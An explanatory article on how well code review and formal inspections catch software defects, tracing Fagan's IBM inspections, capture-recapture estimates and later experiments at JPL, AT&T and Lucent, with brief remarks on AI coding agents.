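# Code review as a check on software errors, from formal inspections to AI coding agents

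## What code review is and how its catch is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the shared code. Reviewers look for defects, which are faults that make a program behave other than intended, and judge whether colleagues will be able to understand and maintain the code. The practice grew out of the inspections that IBM introduced in the 1970s, which were formal reviews with assigned roles, a meeting, checklists and recorded results. Most teams now use a less formal process, in which one or two colleagues read the change on a screen when they have time and write comments next to the lines that concern them.

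How many defects this stops is hard to say, because the answer depends partly on defects that nobody has seen.

### How a change reaches users

Suppose a programmer at an online shop changes the code that computes discounts. She edits the files on her own machine, runs the program and fixes any problems she sees. Then she submits the edit, with a short description, as a pull request (PR), a proposed change for others to review.

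Google, where engineers review essentially every change, has published a step-by-step account of its review process. The author uploads a snapshot of the change, and the review tool shows which lines differ from the existing code. Reviewers comment on those lines and the author responds with a revised snapshot, sometimes over several rounds. A satisfied reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", and the author can then merge it into the shared code. Google also asks for approval from an engineer who owns that part of the code and from one qualified in the programming language's style, though one person often fills all three roles.

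A human reviewer can catch a wrong condition, a missing test, or a design that will cause trouble in a year. They can also notice that new code for applying discounts ignores refunds, even if nobody has thought of testing refunds. In its account of code review, Google puts more weight on keeping code understandable than on correctness, and treats review as one layer of defence among several.

Automated tests, another layer, run the program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they catch the failures that someone thought to write a test for. Tannenbaum's *Continuous Integration* gives Google's rule of thumb, which is to run only fast, reliable tests before the merge and leave the slow ones until afterwards. This is partly to avoid keeping engineers waiting, but the shared code also changes while the tests run. Two changes to different files can each pass alone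 and fail together, which happens most days at Google, and only tests run after the merge catch those clashes. Larger tests then run on the release candidate, the version the team means to ship, and can expose faulty configuration or services that no longer work with each other.

The last step is a staged release. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how engineers give the new version to a small part of the service for a limited time and compare it with the rest. In the worked example, the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail while the engineers detect the problem. This catches defects that appear only under real traffic. It can miss a slowdown that appears only at peak load if the team deploys at a quiet hour, and it misses any defect that the team's measurements don't cover, such as a discount that comes out two percent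 too low without raising an error.

### The detection rate and its missing denominator

The natural measure of any of these checks is its detection rate, the number of defects it finds divided by the number present at the time. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) concludes that this rate can't be measured directly, because the total includes defects that no one has found. The paper lists some substitutes. A team can compare the number of defects per line with that of similar code, which is always possible but very inaccurate. It can estimate the total from the overlap between the defects that different reviewers found. Or it can count all the defects that surface during testing and use, which is the most accurate method but produces a result only long after the project has ended.

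Even a count that includes defects found after review leaves out the ones nobody has found, so the reported detection rate can only overstate how well review worked. If review finds 60 defects and testers and users later find 20 more, the reported rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. If another 20 defects are in code that no one has yet exercised, the true rate is 60%. The same limitation applies to the best-known figures in the field, including the 82% that IBM's Michael Fagan reported for one program, which is a share of the defects ever detected in it.

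The share of defects that review catches affects how many reach users, even when testing stays the same. If a program has 100 defects and review catches 60% of them, 40 remain, and tests that catch half of those let 20 through. If review catches only 20%, 80 remain and the same tests let 40 through, twice as many. To get back to 20, the tests would have to catch three quarters of the remaining defects instead of half. The 60% figure is realistic for formal inspection. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review that put the average at 57%.

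Counting every defect that review finds can overstate how much it helps users. In the same example, tests alone would catch 50 of the 100 defects and miss the other 50. A review that finds 60 defects therefore spares users only 30, because the tests would have caught the other 30. Porter and colleagues found several studies that overlooked this and calculated the cost of every defect found in inspection as though it would have reached a customer.

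"Half of the rest" is also a simplification, because reviewers and tests find different kinds of problems. In an industrial case study of more than 100 inspections, cited by Porter and colleagues, 60% of the issues that inspectors recorded had no effect on how the software ran, so no test could have found them. Other studies found that almost half of the defects found in testing are in the interfaces between components, where inspectors apparently have little success finding them. A team that loses its reviewers therefore can't assume that more testing will catch what they would have caught.

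### Estimating the defects that no one found

Software researchers borrowed capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of animals in a population they can't count directly. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and release them, then check how many of the animals caught on a second day carry marks. In code review, each reviewer's list of defects takes the place of a day's catch.

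Reviewer A finds 12 defects. Reviewer B, working separately, finds 10, and 6 of those are on A's list as well. B has therefore found half of A's defects. If B finds half of all defects, and not just half of A's, then B's 10 are half of the total:

N ≈ (A's finds × B's finds) / shared finds = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **A found it** | 6 | 6 |
| **A missed it** | 4 | about 4 (estimated) |

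Between them the reviewers found 16 distinct defects, so about 4 remain and the pair's detection rate is about 80%.

The estimate assumes that B is as likely to find a defect that A missed as one that A found. Real defects don't meet this condition, because some are obvious to any reader and others require knowledge that neither reviewer has. Suppose the code holds 10 more defects of the second kind. Neither reviewer's list changes, so the estimated total stays at 20 and the estimated detection rate at 80%, but the reviewers have actually found 16 of 30 defects, or 53%.

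*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested capture-recapture on requirements documents whose defects were already known, using the defects that software professionals at NASA found in them. The median estimates were consistently too low. With fewer than four reviewers, no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the median error of the better versions fell to between 5% and 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reported underestimates and proposed a correction based on experience.

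El-Emam and Laitenberger were more hopeful about pairs of reviewers. In their simulations, a variant that allows for reviewers of unequal skill led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than the usual policy of never doing so, though that policy is fairly easy to beat. Many changes today get a single reviewer, so there is often no overlap between reviewers' findings to calculate from.

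### What a second reader adds

Shared blind spots also determine how much a second reviewer is worth. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a given defect with probability q = 0.4. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If their misses tend to coincide, the probability is higher:

P(both miss) = q² + r·q(1 − q)

Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same defects. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap.

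| Correlation r | Both miss | Left over from 100 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 28 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 40 |

One reviewer alone would leave 40. At r = 1 the second one has added nothing except a second approval.

If some defects are harder to find than others, r rises even when the reviewers don't influence each other, as Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Say half the defects are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 40% overall, and if their misses were independent, both would miss 16%. But both miss 1% of the easy defects and 49% of the hard ones, which averages 25%. If A missed a defect, it was probably a hard one, and B will probably miss it too. The paper also proves that, when the same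 method is used repeatedly, assuming independence is always too optimistic unless every defect is equally hard to find.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on two simulated railway signalling programs that held sixteen planted defects. Some students checked the code by reading it and others tested the programs. On average, checkers missed 42.6% of the defects and testers missed 48.3%. From the miss rates for each defect, the researchers calculated that two checkers would both miss 24.4%, compared with 18.1% if they were independent, which makes r about 0.26. A checker and a tester together would miss only 18.9%, even though testers did worse than checkers on their own, because the two groups tended to miss different defects. For example, 94% of the testers missed one defect that only 15% of the checkers missed. The experiment used students and only sixteen defects,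 so I wouldn't rely on the exact value of r, but I think it's sensible to combine checks that miss different defects. This is why people worry about AI reviewers that overlook the same errors as AI authors.

### Planted defects, review comments and later failures

Nobody can directly observe the share of defects that everyday review catches, so researchers study it by planting defects, classifying review comments, and searching the records of later failures.

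Researchers can measure the share of defects that reviewers catch by planting known defects in the code and counting how many they find. For *First Come First Served* (2022), researchers gave participants a five-file change with defects in two of the files, did not mention the defects, and randomly varied which of the two files came first and which came last. Randomizing the order let them isolate the effect of a file's position. In an older experiment that Porter and colleagues describe, 14 graduate students found 30 of 45 planted defects in a program of more than 4,000 lines.

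It is less clear what that 67% means outside the experiment. Planting defects goes back to Mills's work on testing at IBM in 1972, and Briand and colleagues report the standing objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The researcher also chooses the mix of defects. The result shows how well reviewers find those defects under those conditions, but it is little help in estimating how many defects an ordinary change contains.

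Researchers collect review comments from real work and sort them by subject to see what reviewers pay attention to. Reviewers often focus on things other than whether the program works. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a finding that 75% of the defects reviewers catch would hinder later development without breaking anything now. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 8,639 review threads from open-source projects after discarding the obviously poor ones. A language model then removed threads about style, naming, tests and similar subjects, along with concerns that the discussion had cleared up or rejected, which left 865.

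Comments, however, supply only the numerator of the catch rate, because a defect that nobody noticed leaves no comment. An approval without comment looks the same whether the code was clean or the reviewer never read it. A good comment also doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that the repair may be incomplete, or that someone may later undo it. Researchers also measure different things. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, describe an earlier survey of 112 studies that counted 457 different metrics.

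Records of later failures are the best evidence on escaped defects, which pass review and turn up later in testing or in use. They include defect reports, production incidents (failures in the running service that a merged change caused) and reverts, in which a team undoes a merged change. Counting what reviewers find can't replace these records, and *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) criticizes earlier work for relying on that count without examining the long-term effect on defects.

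It is hard to trace a failure back to the change that caused it. The usual method, SZZ, takes the lines that a repair altered and attributes the failure to the change that last touched them. If someone merely tidied those lines after the error was introduced, SZZ identifies the wrong change. Yang and colleagues had a language model check the 1,168 strongest-looking links that SZZ produced across their projects, and only 736 passed.

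Failure records also leave out defects that no one has run into yet, and they don't show on their own that review caused a difference in failure rates. A team may well send its riskiest changes to its most careful reviewers, and those changes can fail more often than the rest even if the reviewers did an excellent job.

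## IBM's formal inspections, 1972 to 1986

Michael Fagan came to software from hardware, where an error in a manufactured chip meant scrapping the parts, correcting the design and running the whole batch again. He recalled in *A History of Software Inspections* (2002) that he used to have teams of engineers read through hardware designs that had already passed exhaustive testing, and that they found many defects the tests had missed. When he moved to software in 1971, his new colleagues treated fixing defects as a natural part of programming. Nobody knew how much effort it took, and estimates ran from 30% to 80% of all development work.

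Fagan tried the same kind of reading on his own project, a part of an operating system. His peers ridiculed the idea and told him to manage projects the way everyone else did. Radice dates the start of the method to 1972 in *Improving Code Quality with Software Inspections*. Over three and a half years, Fagan's team varied the number of inspectors and their roles, measured the results and interviewed the people involved. Several hundred developers and managers took part, and the team kept adjusting the method until further changes brought no improvement.

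Inspections were meant to save money by catching defects early. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, the 1976 paper that made the method known, Fagan wrote that repairing a defect early cost a tenth to a hundredth as much as repairing it in the last half of development. A wrong assumption in a design takes minutes to change on paper. Once programmers have written code that relies on it, someone has to trace the failure back to the assumption, change all the code that depends on it and run the tests again. Fagan therefore placed one inspection at the end of detailed design and another after the code first compiled cleanly, before testing.

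### The procedure

A normal team had four people. The moderator ran the inspection and was a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project. The other three were the designer, the coder, and the tester. If one person had both designed the program and written the code, they took the designer's role and a programmer from a similar project acted as coder.

The inspection began with an overview, in which the designer explained the work to the others. IBM usually skipped the overview when inspecting code, because the same people had already inspected the design. Each member then prepared alone by studying the material and a list of the most common defect types from recent inspections.

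At the meeting, one member paraphrased the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. Fagan usually gave this job to the coder. IBM's 1978 manual for customers, *Inspections in Application Development*, called for someone other than the author, because the author's own interpretation might hide an error. The others interrupted with questions. As soon as they recognized a defect, the moderator wrote down its type and severity, and the reading went on.

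The team looked for defects and left solutions for later. The moderator noted obvious repairs, but nobody was to redesign the program or debate alternatives. Fagan thought a team worked best with a single objective, and he later reported that adding a second made inspections significantly worse at finding defects. He also limited each session to two hours, because detection fell off after that until people had done something else. A team could hold two sessions a day. The meeting accounted for much of an inspection's cost. Porter and colleagues describe a later study which found that dropping it would lose only about 5% of the defects.

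The moderator had a day to write a report. The author then did the rework, fixing everything on the list, and in the follow-up the moderator checked that each item was resolved. If the rework had changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again. Repairs can introduce new defects, and the author otherwise made them unsupervised.

Inspectors worked from checklists. For code, they checked whether a branch tested the correct condition, X = ON or X = OFF, and whether a call to another module passed all the parameters that module needed. IBM built the lists from its own records. In a sample tally of 348 defects from code inspections, 26% were logic errors, 22% were design errors and 15% were in the prologue, the descriptive comments at the top of a module. Fagan eventually dropped the checklists because a compiler or another tool could find many of the items, and he wanted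 people to focus on defects that would otherwise surface in testing or in use.

The inspection records gave managers a count of each programmer's mistakes. Fagan insisted that managers never use this count to judge performance, and NASA's software handbook includes the same rule.

In a walk-through, IBM's existing practice, the developer called the meeting, chose the reviewers and usually led them through the work. The project could then move on without formal approval. After an inspection, the moderator had to certify the repairs before the work could go to the next phase.

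### The 1976 results

The best-known result comes from the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote an eight-module program in COBOL, a business programming language, in 1975. The program had 4,439 statements, not counting comments. Three to five people took part in each inspection.

| Stage | Defects found per thousand statements |
|---|---|
| Design and code inspections | 38 |
| Unit test (each module tested separately) | 8 |
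| Acceptance test, including preparation | 0 |
| First six months of use | 0 |

Inspectors therefore found 38 of the 46 defects per thousand statements, which is the 82% Fagan reported. In the whole program, they found roughly 169 of 204 defects.

The 82% comes from one small program and combines the results of two inspections. If every defect had been present from the design onwards and the two inspections were equally good, each would have needed to find only 58% of the defects present, because two inspections that each miss 42% together miss about 18%. This is only a rough guide to how far below 82% the figure for a single inspection may be, since coders add defects that no design inspection could have found. In a case from systems programming (operating systems and similar software), Fagan reported that the two inspections together found about two thirds of the defects recorded during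 development, and that each alone found less.

Like any such rate, the 82% excludes undiscovered defects. If another 4 defects per thousand statements were still hidden after six months of use, the rate would fall to 76%.

Aetna's programmers finished the design, code and unit tests in 46.5 programmer-days, including the inspection meetings. The department's estimating program had predicted 62, so Fagan reported a saving of 25%. He measured this saving against a forecast, and nobody built the same program without inspections. If the estimate was a third too high, he would have reported the same 25% even if inspections saved no time.

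IBM's own study made a better comparison, between a project that used inspections and similar projects that used walk-throughs. Three designers and 13 programmers built a moderately complex piece of an operating system, with inspections after detailed design, coding and unit test. Relative to walk-throughs, the design inspection saved 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines and the code inspection saved 51, after subtracting the time spent inspecting and repairing. The third inspection took 20 hours more than it saved, and IBM dropped it. Overall, coding productivity rose by 23%.

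People may work harder when they know someone is studying them, so once inspections had become routine, Fagan measured a randomly chosen piece of ordinary work. The gain there was 22%, so the novelty of the trial is unlikely to explain the earlier result.

To assess quality, IBM compared the inspected component with one that a team had built in a similar way using walk-throughs. Equivalent testing between unit test and system test found 38% fewer defects per thousand lines in the inspected code. This comparison is more useful than Aetna's 82% because it measures what inspection added over an existing form of review. But it covers only two components, and IBM did not randomly assign the methods to teams, so a stronger team or an easier component could account for some of the difference.

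### The cost of reading a thousand lines

For systems programming, Fagan expected inspectors to prepare at 125 lines of code an hour and to cover 150 lines an hour in the meeting. With four people and a thousand lines:

Preparation: 4 × 1,000 / 125 = 32 person-hours

Meeting: 4 × 1,000 / 150 ≈ 27 person-hours

That is about 59 person-hours before repairs. Fagan put the total for a four-person inspection, from overview through follow-up, at 90 to 100 person-hours. The gap depends mostly on how much rework the inspection creates and on whether the team is reading code or a design, since designs take longer.

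| Person-hours per thousand lines | Code | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | – | 8 |
| Preparation | 32 | 40 |
| Meeting | 27 | 31 |
| Rework | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 99 |

The design column matches Fagan's total, but the code column, which uses his planning figure of 16 hours for rework, falls short. Programmers in the operating-system study spent 36 hours per thousand lines on rework after the code inspection, which would bring the code total to about 95.

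The calendar time is harder to absorb. Each inspector needs eight hours of preparation, and IBM doubted anyone could manage more than four in a day. The meeting takes almost seven hours, which means four sessions over two more days. So a team needs at least four working days to inspect a thousand lines, even if everyone is free at the right times. Porter and colleagues report that a typical release of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch added or changed about half a million lines and required roughly 1,500 inspections. For one release, they estimated that inspections stretched the schedule from 60 weeks to 70. They thought studies of inspection had often understated its burden by leaving out such delays.

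Aetna's inspectors read much faster, at 709 statements an hour when preparing for the code inspection and 539 in the meeting. At those speeds, four people would need only 13 person-hours per thousand statements. Fagan expected business applications to go faster than systems code, and this one may have been easy to follow. Even so, the field's most famous detection rate comes from people reading about four to six times as fast as Fagan planned for systems code, so it isn't evidence for his slower rates.

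### Fagan's follow-up and the record at JPL

In 1986 Fagan published a follow-up with more industrial cases, which Porter and colleagues summarize. Alongside Aetna's 82%, he reported that inspectors found 93% of all the defects ever detected in a 6,000-line program at IBM. Standard Bank of South Africa inspected a project of 143,000 lines and cut the cost of corrective maintenance by 95%. The bank's project counters the complaint that inspection had worked only on small programs, but its reported result is a cost saving and doesn't include a detection rate. Porter and colleagues also caution that these workplaces differed in many other ways, including their programming languages, tools and the maturity of their development process. Fagan was also reporting on his own method, and his collection of successes doesn't show how often inspection disappoints.

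The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's uncrewed planetary missions, kept a broader record. In *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, Kelly, Sherif and Hops analysed 203 inspections from five projects between February 1987 and April 1990. Only 34 were of source code. Most of the rest covered requirements, designs and test plans, so the averages mainly describe document inspections.

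An average inspection involved 5.2 people and took 27.7 staff hours. It found 4.2 major defects, which would make the system fail in operation or miss a requirement, and 13 minor ones. Finding a defect took 1.1 hours, and repairing and checking it took another 0.5. Recent JPL projects had needed 5 to 17 hours to fix each defect found in formal testing, which is 10 to 34 times the 0.5 hours needed after an inspection. This supports the lower part of Fagan's range of 10 to 100.

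But this comparison overstates the time inspection saved. Three quarters of the defects were minor, and the largest category was lack of clarity. As Porter and colleagues point out, many of them didn't affect how the software behaved, so nobody would have spent 5 to 17 hours on each in testing. Dividing the 27.7 hours among only the major defects gives 6.6 hours each. Inspection may still have removed serious defects in less time than testing, but by a much smaller margin than the figures of 0.5 and 5 to 17 hours suggest.

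JPL's inspectors found fewer defects per page when they had more pages to cover. Meetings ran for at most two hours, so inspectors had to read longer documents faster, and JPL advised moderators to cover no more than 40 pages. Moderators may also have put more pages into a session when the material was simple and so had fewer defects to find. JPL's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

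JPL also had single reviewers read code in what it called audits, and found that inspection teams did better by a factor of three. All of the audited code was new, compared with 41% of the inspected code. New code would normally have more defects, so the teams' real advantage may have been larger, but this is a guess without a count of the defects in each sample. Kelly and colleagues did not track the defects that inspectors missed, so they could not calculate a detection rate. They also left out eleven reports of inspections that had broken the basic rules, so the results describe inspections that followed those rules.

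### Capers Jones's industry averages

Capers Jones, a consultant who had worked at IBM in the 1970s, published the broadest set of figures. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) gives a range of detection rates for each kind of check.

| Check | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal design inspection | 65% | 87% | 97% |
| Formal code inspection | 60% | 85% | 96% |
| Informal peer review | 35% | 50% | 60% |
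| Desk checking (authors reading their own code) | 25% | 45% | 55% |
| Unit test, manual | 15% | 38% | 50% |

Jones drew on what he described as more than 13,000 projects. He added up the defects found during development and those that customers reported in the first 90 days after release. He did not say how he chose the projects, how many used formal inspections or how consistently their staff recorded defects, and he did not publish the raw data. The 90-day limit also raises the rates, as Jones pointed out about a rival benchmarking group that stopped counting after 30 days.

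Jones's figures also vary. IfSQ's *Inspection catches 70% of defects* summarizes a 1996 article in which he said that design and code inspections together usually remove at least 70% of defects. By 2011 he was reporting an average of 85% for code inspection alone. A year later, in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, he wrote that inspections were "consistently topping 85%", which is hard to reconcile with an average of 85% and a minimum of 60%. In the same article he promoted his estimating software and complained that most companies don't measure what they spend on repairing defects.

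The 2011 article also contains an arithmetic error. In a worked example, unit testing finds 1,900 of 5,000 defects and the repairs introduce 133 new ones. That should leave 3,233, but Jones subtracted the new defects instead of adding them and got 2,967.

Formal inspection plausibly catches more errors than informal review, as Jones's table indicates, and IBM's comparison with walk-throughs supports this. Jones's exact percentages are much less reliable. His 85% for code inspection is far above the 57% average from the literature review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite, and he published too little about his projects for anyone to explain the difference.

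## Experiments on what inspectors find, 1978 to 2009

Records like JPL's and Jones's can't show how the same people would have done with another method. In an experiment, researchers decide who uses which method on which program, so differences in the results are easier to explain. Several experimenters also started with a list of known defects, so they could calculate what fraction of those defects the inspectors found.

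### Reading compared with testing

In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978), Myers had 59 experienced professionals look for errors in a small program using seven methods. One method, a combined walk-through and inspection, worked about as well as methods that involved running the program. The most effective methods, judged by both errors found and cost, used pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. Myers also found very large differences between individuals, which may help explain why pooling worked.

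Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, reused Myers's text-formatting program and kept nine of its defects. They added a plotting routine, a set of list-handling functions and a small database, bringing the total to 34 known defects. The original programmers had made at least 19 of these by mistake, so the usual objection to planted defects applies less. The participants were 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation.

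Each participant worked alone and used three methods, each on a different program:

- **Code reading:** they worked out what each small piece of code did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification.
- **Functional testing:** they chose inputs from the specification and checked the program's output, without seeing the code.
- **Structural testing:** they read the code and wrote tests that executed every statement. Only afterwards did they get the specification, to judge whether the output was right.

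Among the professionals, code readers found on average 16 percentage points more of a program's defects than testers did (95% confidence interval 10 to 22). They also found more defects per hour, even though the professionals mostly used functional testing in their jobs and the researchers had given them code with no comments. In one of the two student groups, readers and functional testers did equally well and both beat structural testers. In the other, which had only 13 students, no method did better than the rest.

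Code readers were better than testers at finding defects in the interfaces between parts of a program. This conflicts with the industrial evidence that inspectors do badly on interfaces. The programs in the experiment were small enough for one person to read both sides of an interface, which reviewers of a large system often can't do. When Basili and Selby asked the professionals to estimate what share of the defects they had found, the code readers were the most accurate and the functional testers the least.

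Neither experiment tested a full inspection team on code that was already reliable. *An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection* (So, Lim and colleagues, 1995) came closer, though its teams had only two people. Three teams each inspected the same four Pascal programs, which were 573 to 906 lines long and had four known defects apiece. Earlier researchers had run more than 1.1 million random tests on each program.

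| Team | Members | Known defects found, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A first-year graduate student and an engineer with seven years in industry | 7 |
| B | Two engineers with four years each in industry | 2 |
| C | Two graduate students, one with three years in industry | 13 |

The average detection rate was 46%, with teams ranging from 13% to 81%. The team of two working engineers had the lowest rate. Team A found a defect that the random tests and three earlier readers had all missed. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the hours a team spent and the defects it found, though twelve inspections are too few to rule out a link.

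### Preparation and the meeting

Fagan expected inspectors to prepare alone only to understand the program, then find the defects together at the meeting. Lawrence Votta of AT&T checked this in a study of design inspections. Inspectors found about 5% of the defects at the meeting and had already found the rest while preparing. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, by McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, says that Votta studied 20 inspections, while a later paper that he co-wrote says 50.

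In other studies, inspection meetings found a larger share of the defects. Watts Humphrey, who wrote widely on software management, put the share at about 25%, and researchers who followed code inspections at Lucent Technologies, formerly part of AT&T, measured 30%. Inspectors still found most defects while preparing individually, but the meetings added a substantial number.

McCarthy and colleagues looked for the reason by surveying AT&T developers. They learned that some looked for defects while preparing and others, like Fagan's inspectors, only familiarized themselves with the code. A team with more of the second kind will find more defects at the meeting. The researchers also checked their field notes, which recorded how defects came up at the meeting for 40% of the code inspections. Only 30% of the defects first found at those meetings had emerged during or just after a visible discussion.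 If that was typical, group discussion produced about a tenth of all the defects found, and much of the meeting's remaining contribution may have come from people looking at the code a second time.

To test this, McCarthy and colleagues designed an experiment in which some teams replaced the meeting with a second period of solitary reading. Teams of three searched requirements documents for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control, which had 42 and 26 known, naturally occurring defects, respectively. Each of the two phases lasted up to two and a half hours. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on this line of research, gives the results for 21 graduate students and 27 professionals. The teams that read twice and never met found the most defects, and their whole advantage came from the second phase. They also raised the most false alarms. Teams that met found five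 of the 42 water-level defects more often than teams that didn't, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five.

The experiment used requirements documents, so its result may not carry over to code, although the slides also mention an industrial study of 3,000 inspections in which teams without meetings did as well as teams with them. The benefit also depended on people spending the meeting time on more reading, so a company that cancels its meetings and uses the time for other work shouldn't expect the same result.

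### The Lucent experiment

The Lucent inspections were part of an experiment on a live project, reported in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997). The researchers followed a team of six developers who were writing a compiler for the programmers of the 5ESS telephone switch. The compiler contained more than 55,000 new lines of C++. Between June 1994 and December 1995 the researchers collected data on 88 inspections, which typically covered about 300 lines each.

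The main pool of reviewers was the six developers and five colleagues from other projects. All had been with the organization for at least five years, but few had much experience with C++. Harvey Siy, one of the researchers, joined the project to run the experiment. Whenever a piece of code was ready, he randomly chose the reviewers and the arrangement, and he sat in on 125 of the 130 meetings.

| Arrangement | Inspections |
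|---|---|
| One team of one reviewer | 7 |
| One team of two | 26 |
| One team of four (Lucent's usual practice) | 13 |
| Two teams of one | 23 |
| Two teams of two | 19 |

In nine of the inspections with two teams, the author had to repair the first team's finds before the second team started.

Single reviewers found the fewest defects per line. Teams of two did as well as teams of four, and splitting the same number of reviewers into two teams made no difference. Repairing the code between the two teams' reviews brought no reliable gain either, but with two reviewers per team it increased the median time between the request and the last meeting from 10 working days to 20. The researchers dropped that arrangement early, along with the single reviewers, because they had promised not to endanger the project.

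Across all the arrangements, preparation and meetings took a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines. Fagan's planned rates imply about 59 person-hours for a team of four, but most of Lucent's teams were smaller. Only 18% of the issues recorded at the meetings turned out to be defects that affected how the program worked.

Porter and colleagues concluded that a company could cut its usual team from four people to two without finding fewer defects, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. Individual reviewers found as many defects per line in teams of four as in teams of two, and reviewers on the same team rarely found the same defect, so four people should have arrived at the meeting with about twice as many defects as two. The researchers suggested that larger teams rejected more suspected defects at the meeting, possibly including real ones. The comparison also included only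 13 inspections by teams of four, and results varied so widely within each arrangement that the experiment may have missed a real difference.

Edward Weller's industrial data favour larger teams. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors that summarizes research on inspection, cites his analysis of more than 6,000 code inspections. Teams of four found 29% to 108% more errors than teams of three, depending on how fast they read. Nobody at Lucent tried teams of three, so the two results don't directly conflict. Unless managers assigned team sizes at random, though, they may have put more people on the code that worried them most.

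### The people and the code

Lucent's results varied so much that the researchers looked for other causes. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), presented a statistical model of the number of defects each inspection found. The shares below are calculated from the paper's sums of squares.

| Factor | Share of the variation in defects found |
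|---|---|
| Size of the code | 16% |
| Which part of the compiler it belonged to | 12% |
| Whether reviewer B took part | 9% |
| Whether reviewer F took part | 9% |
| Team size, number of teams and repair between teams | 2% |
| Unexplained | 52% |

The people and the code together account for about 46% of the variation, and the procedure for only 2%. But the first two rows don't measure how well anyone inspected, because longer or harder code usually has more defects to find. The effect of which part of the compiler was inspected is also mixed up with who wrote that part and when. Inspectors found the fewest defects in the symbol table, where one programmer wrote 17 of the 19 pieces. This could mean that the work was easy or that the programmer was good.

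The two reviewers' shares are better evidence about inspection, because Siy had assigned reviewers at random. But the shares are probably too high, since the researchers picked B and F out of eleven people after seeing which ones improved the model. The 2% for procedure covers only the arrangements that Lucent tried. The experiment didn't compare inspection with a quick glance at the code, so it can't show that procedure in general hardly matters.

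The follow-up also weakens the case against single reviewers. Reviewer F, whose presence mattered in every version of the model, happened never to inspect alone. Once the researchers accounted for differences in code and reviewers, team size no longer had a significant effect. The experiment had only seven inspections by lone reviewers, too few to establish how much a second person adds.

Reviewers also differed in what they reported. H and I raised few issues of any kind. J and K raised many, but their colleagues rejected most of them. E and G mostly commented on style and maintainability. The compiler's own developers raised more issues on average than the outsiders, and a very high share of the developers' issues concerned maintenance, possibly because they expected to maintain the code themselves. Counting someone's comments is therefore a poor way to judge how many defects they catch.

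### How fast people can read

Fagan planned for inspectors to cover 125 to 150 lines of systems code an hour. Several later studies found that faster readers caught fewer of the errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarizes these studies, including figures that Russell published in 1991. The last column multiplies Russell's reading speeds by his figures for errors found.

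| Lines read per hour | Defects found per thousand lines | Defects found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 37 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 15 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 8 | 6.0 |

Inspectors found 78% fewer defects per line at 750 lines an hour than at 150. But they found about as many per hour, because they covered five times as much code. In 20 hours, a team could read 3,000 lines slowly and find 111 defects, or read 15,000 lines quickly and find 120. If the other 12,000 lines would otherwise go unread, as they might in a company whose coding agents produce more code than its staff can read, the fast team does slightly better by this measure. However, all 15,000 lines have then passed inspection, even though slow readers might have found more than 400 further defects in them.

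This calculation assumes that speed caused the difference, which Russell's figures can't establish. As at JPL, people may have gone faster through simple material that had fewer defects. Finding defects also slows readers down, because they have to stop, make sure and write each one down. At Lucent, preparation time correlated only weakly with defects found (0.26), and Porter and colleagues left it out of their model because they couldn't tell how far each caused the other.

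Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, did more to rule out other explanations. They used data from the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers log their time and defects and review their own work before testing it. In two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, review speed had a significant effect on the share of defects found, even after the researchers controlled for each developer's ability and other differences. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, programmers found more than half of the defects present when reviewing code and nearly two thirds when reviewing designs.

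These programmers were checking their own work, so this wasn't code review in the usual sense. A colleague needs time to work out what the author intended, but is less likely to share the author's mistaken assumptions. The study supports 200 lines an hour as a sensible limit, though it doesn't show that detection drops sharply just above that rate. CMCrossroads reports a software vendor's study that advised staying below 500 lines an hour.

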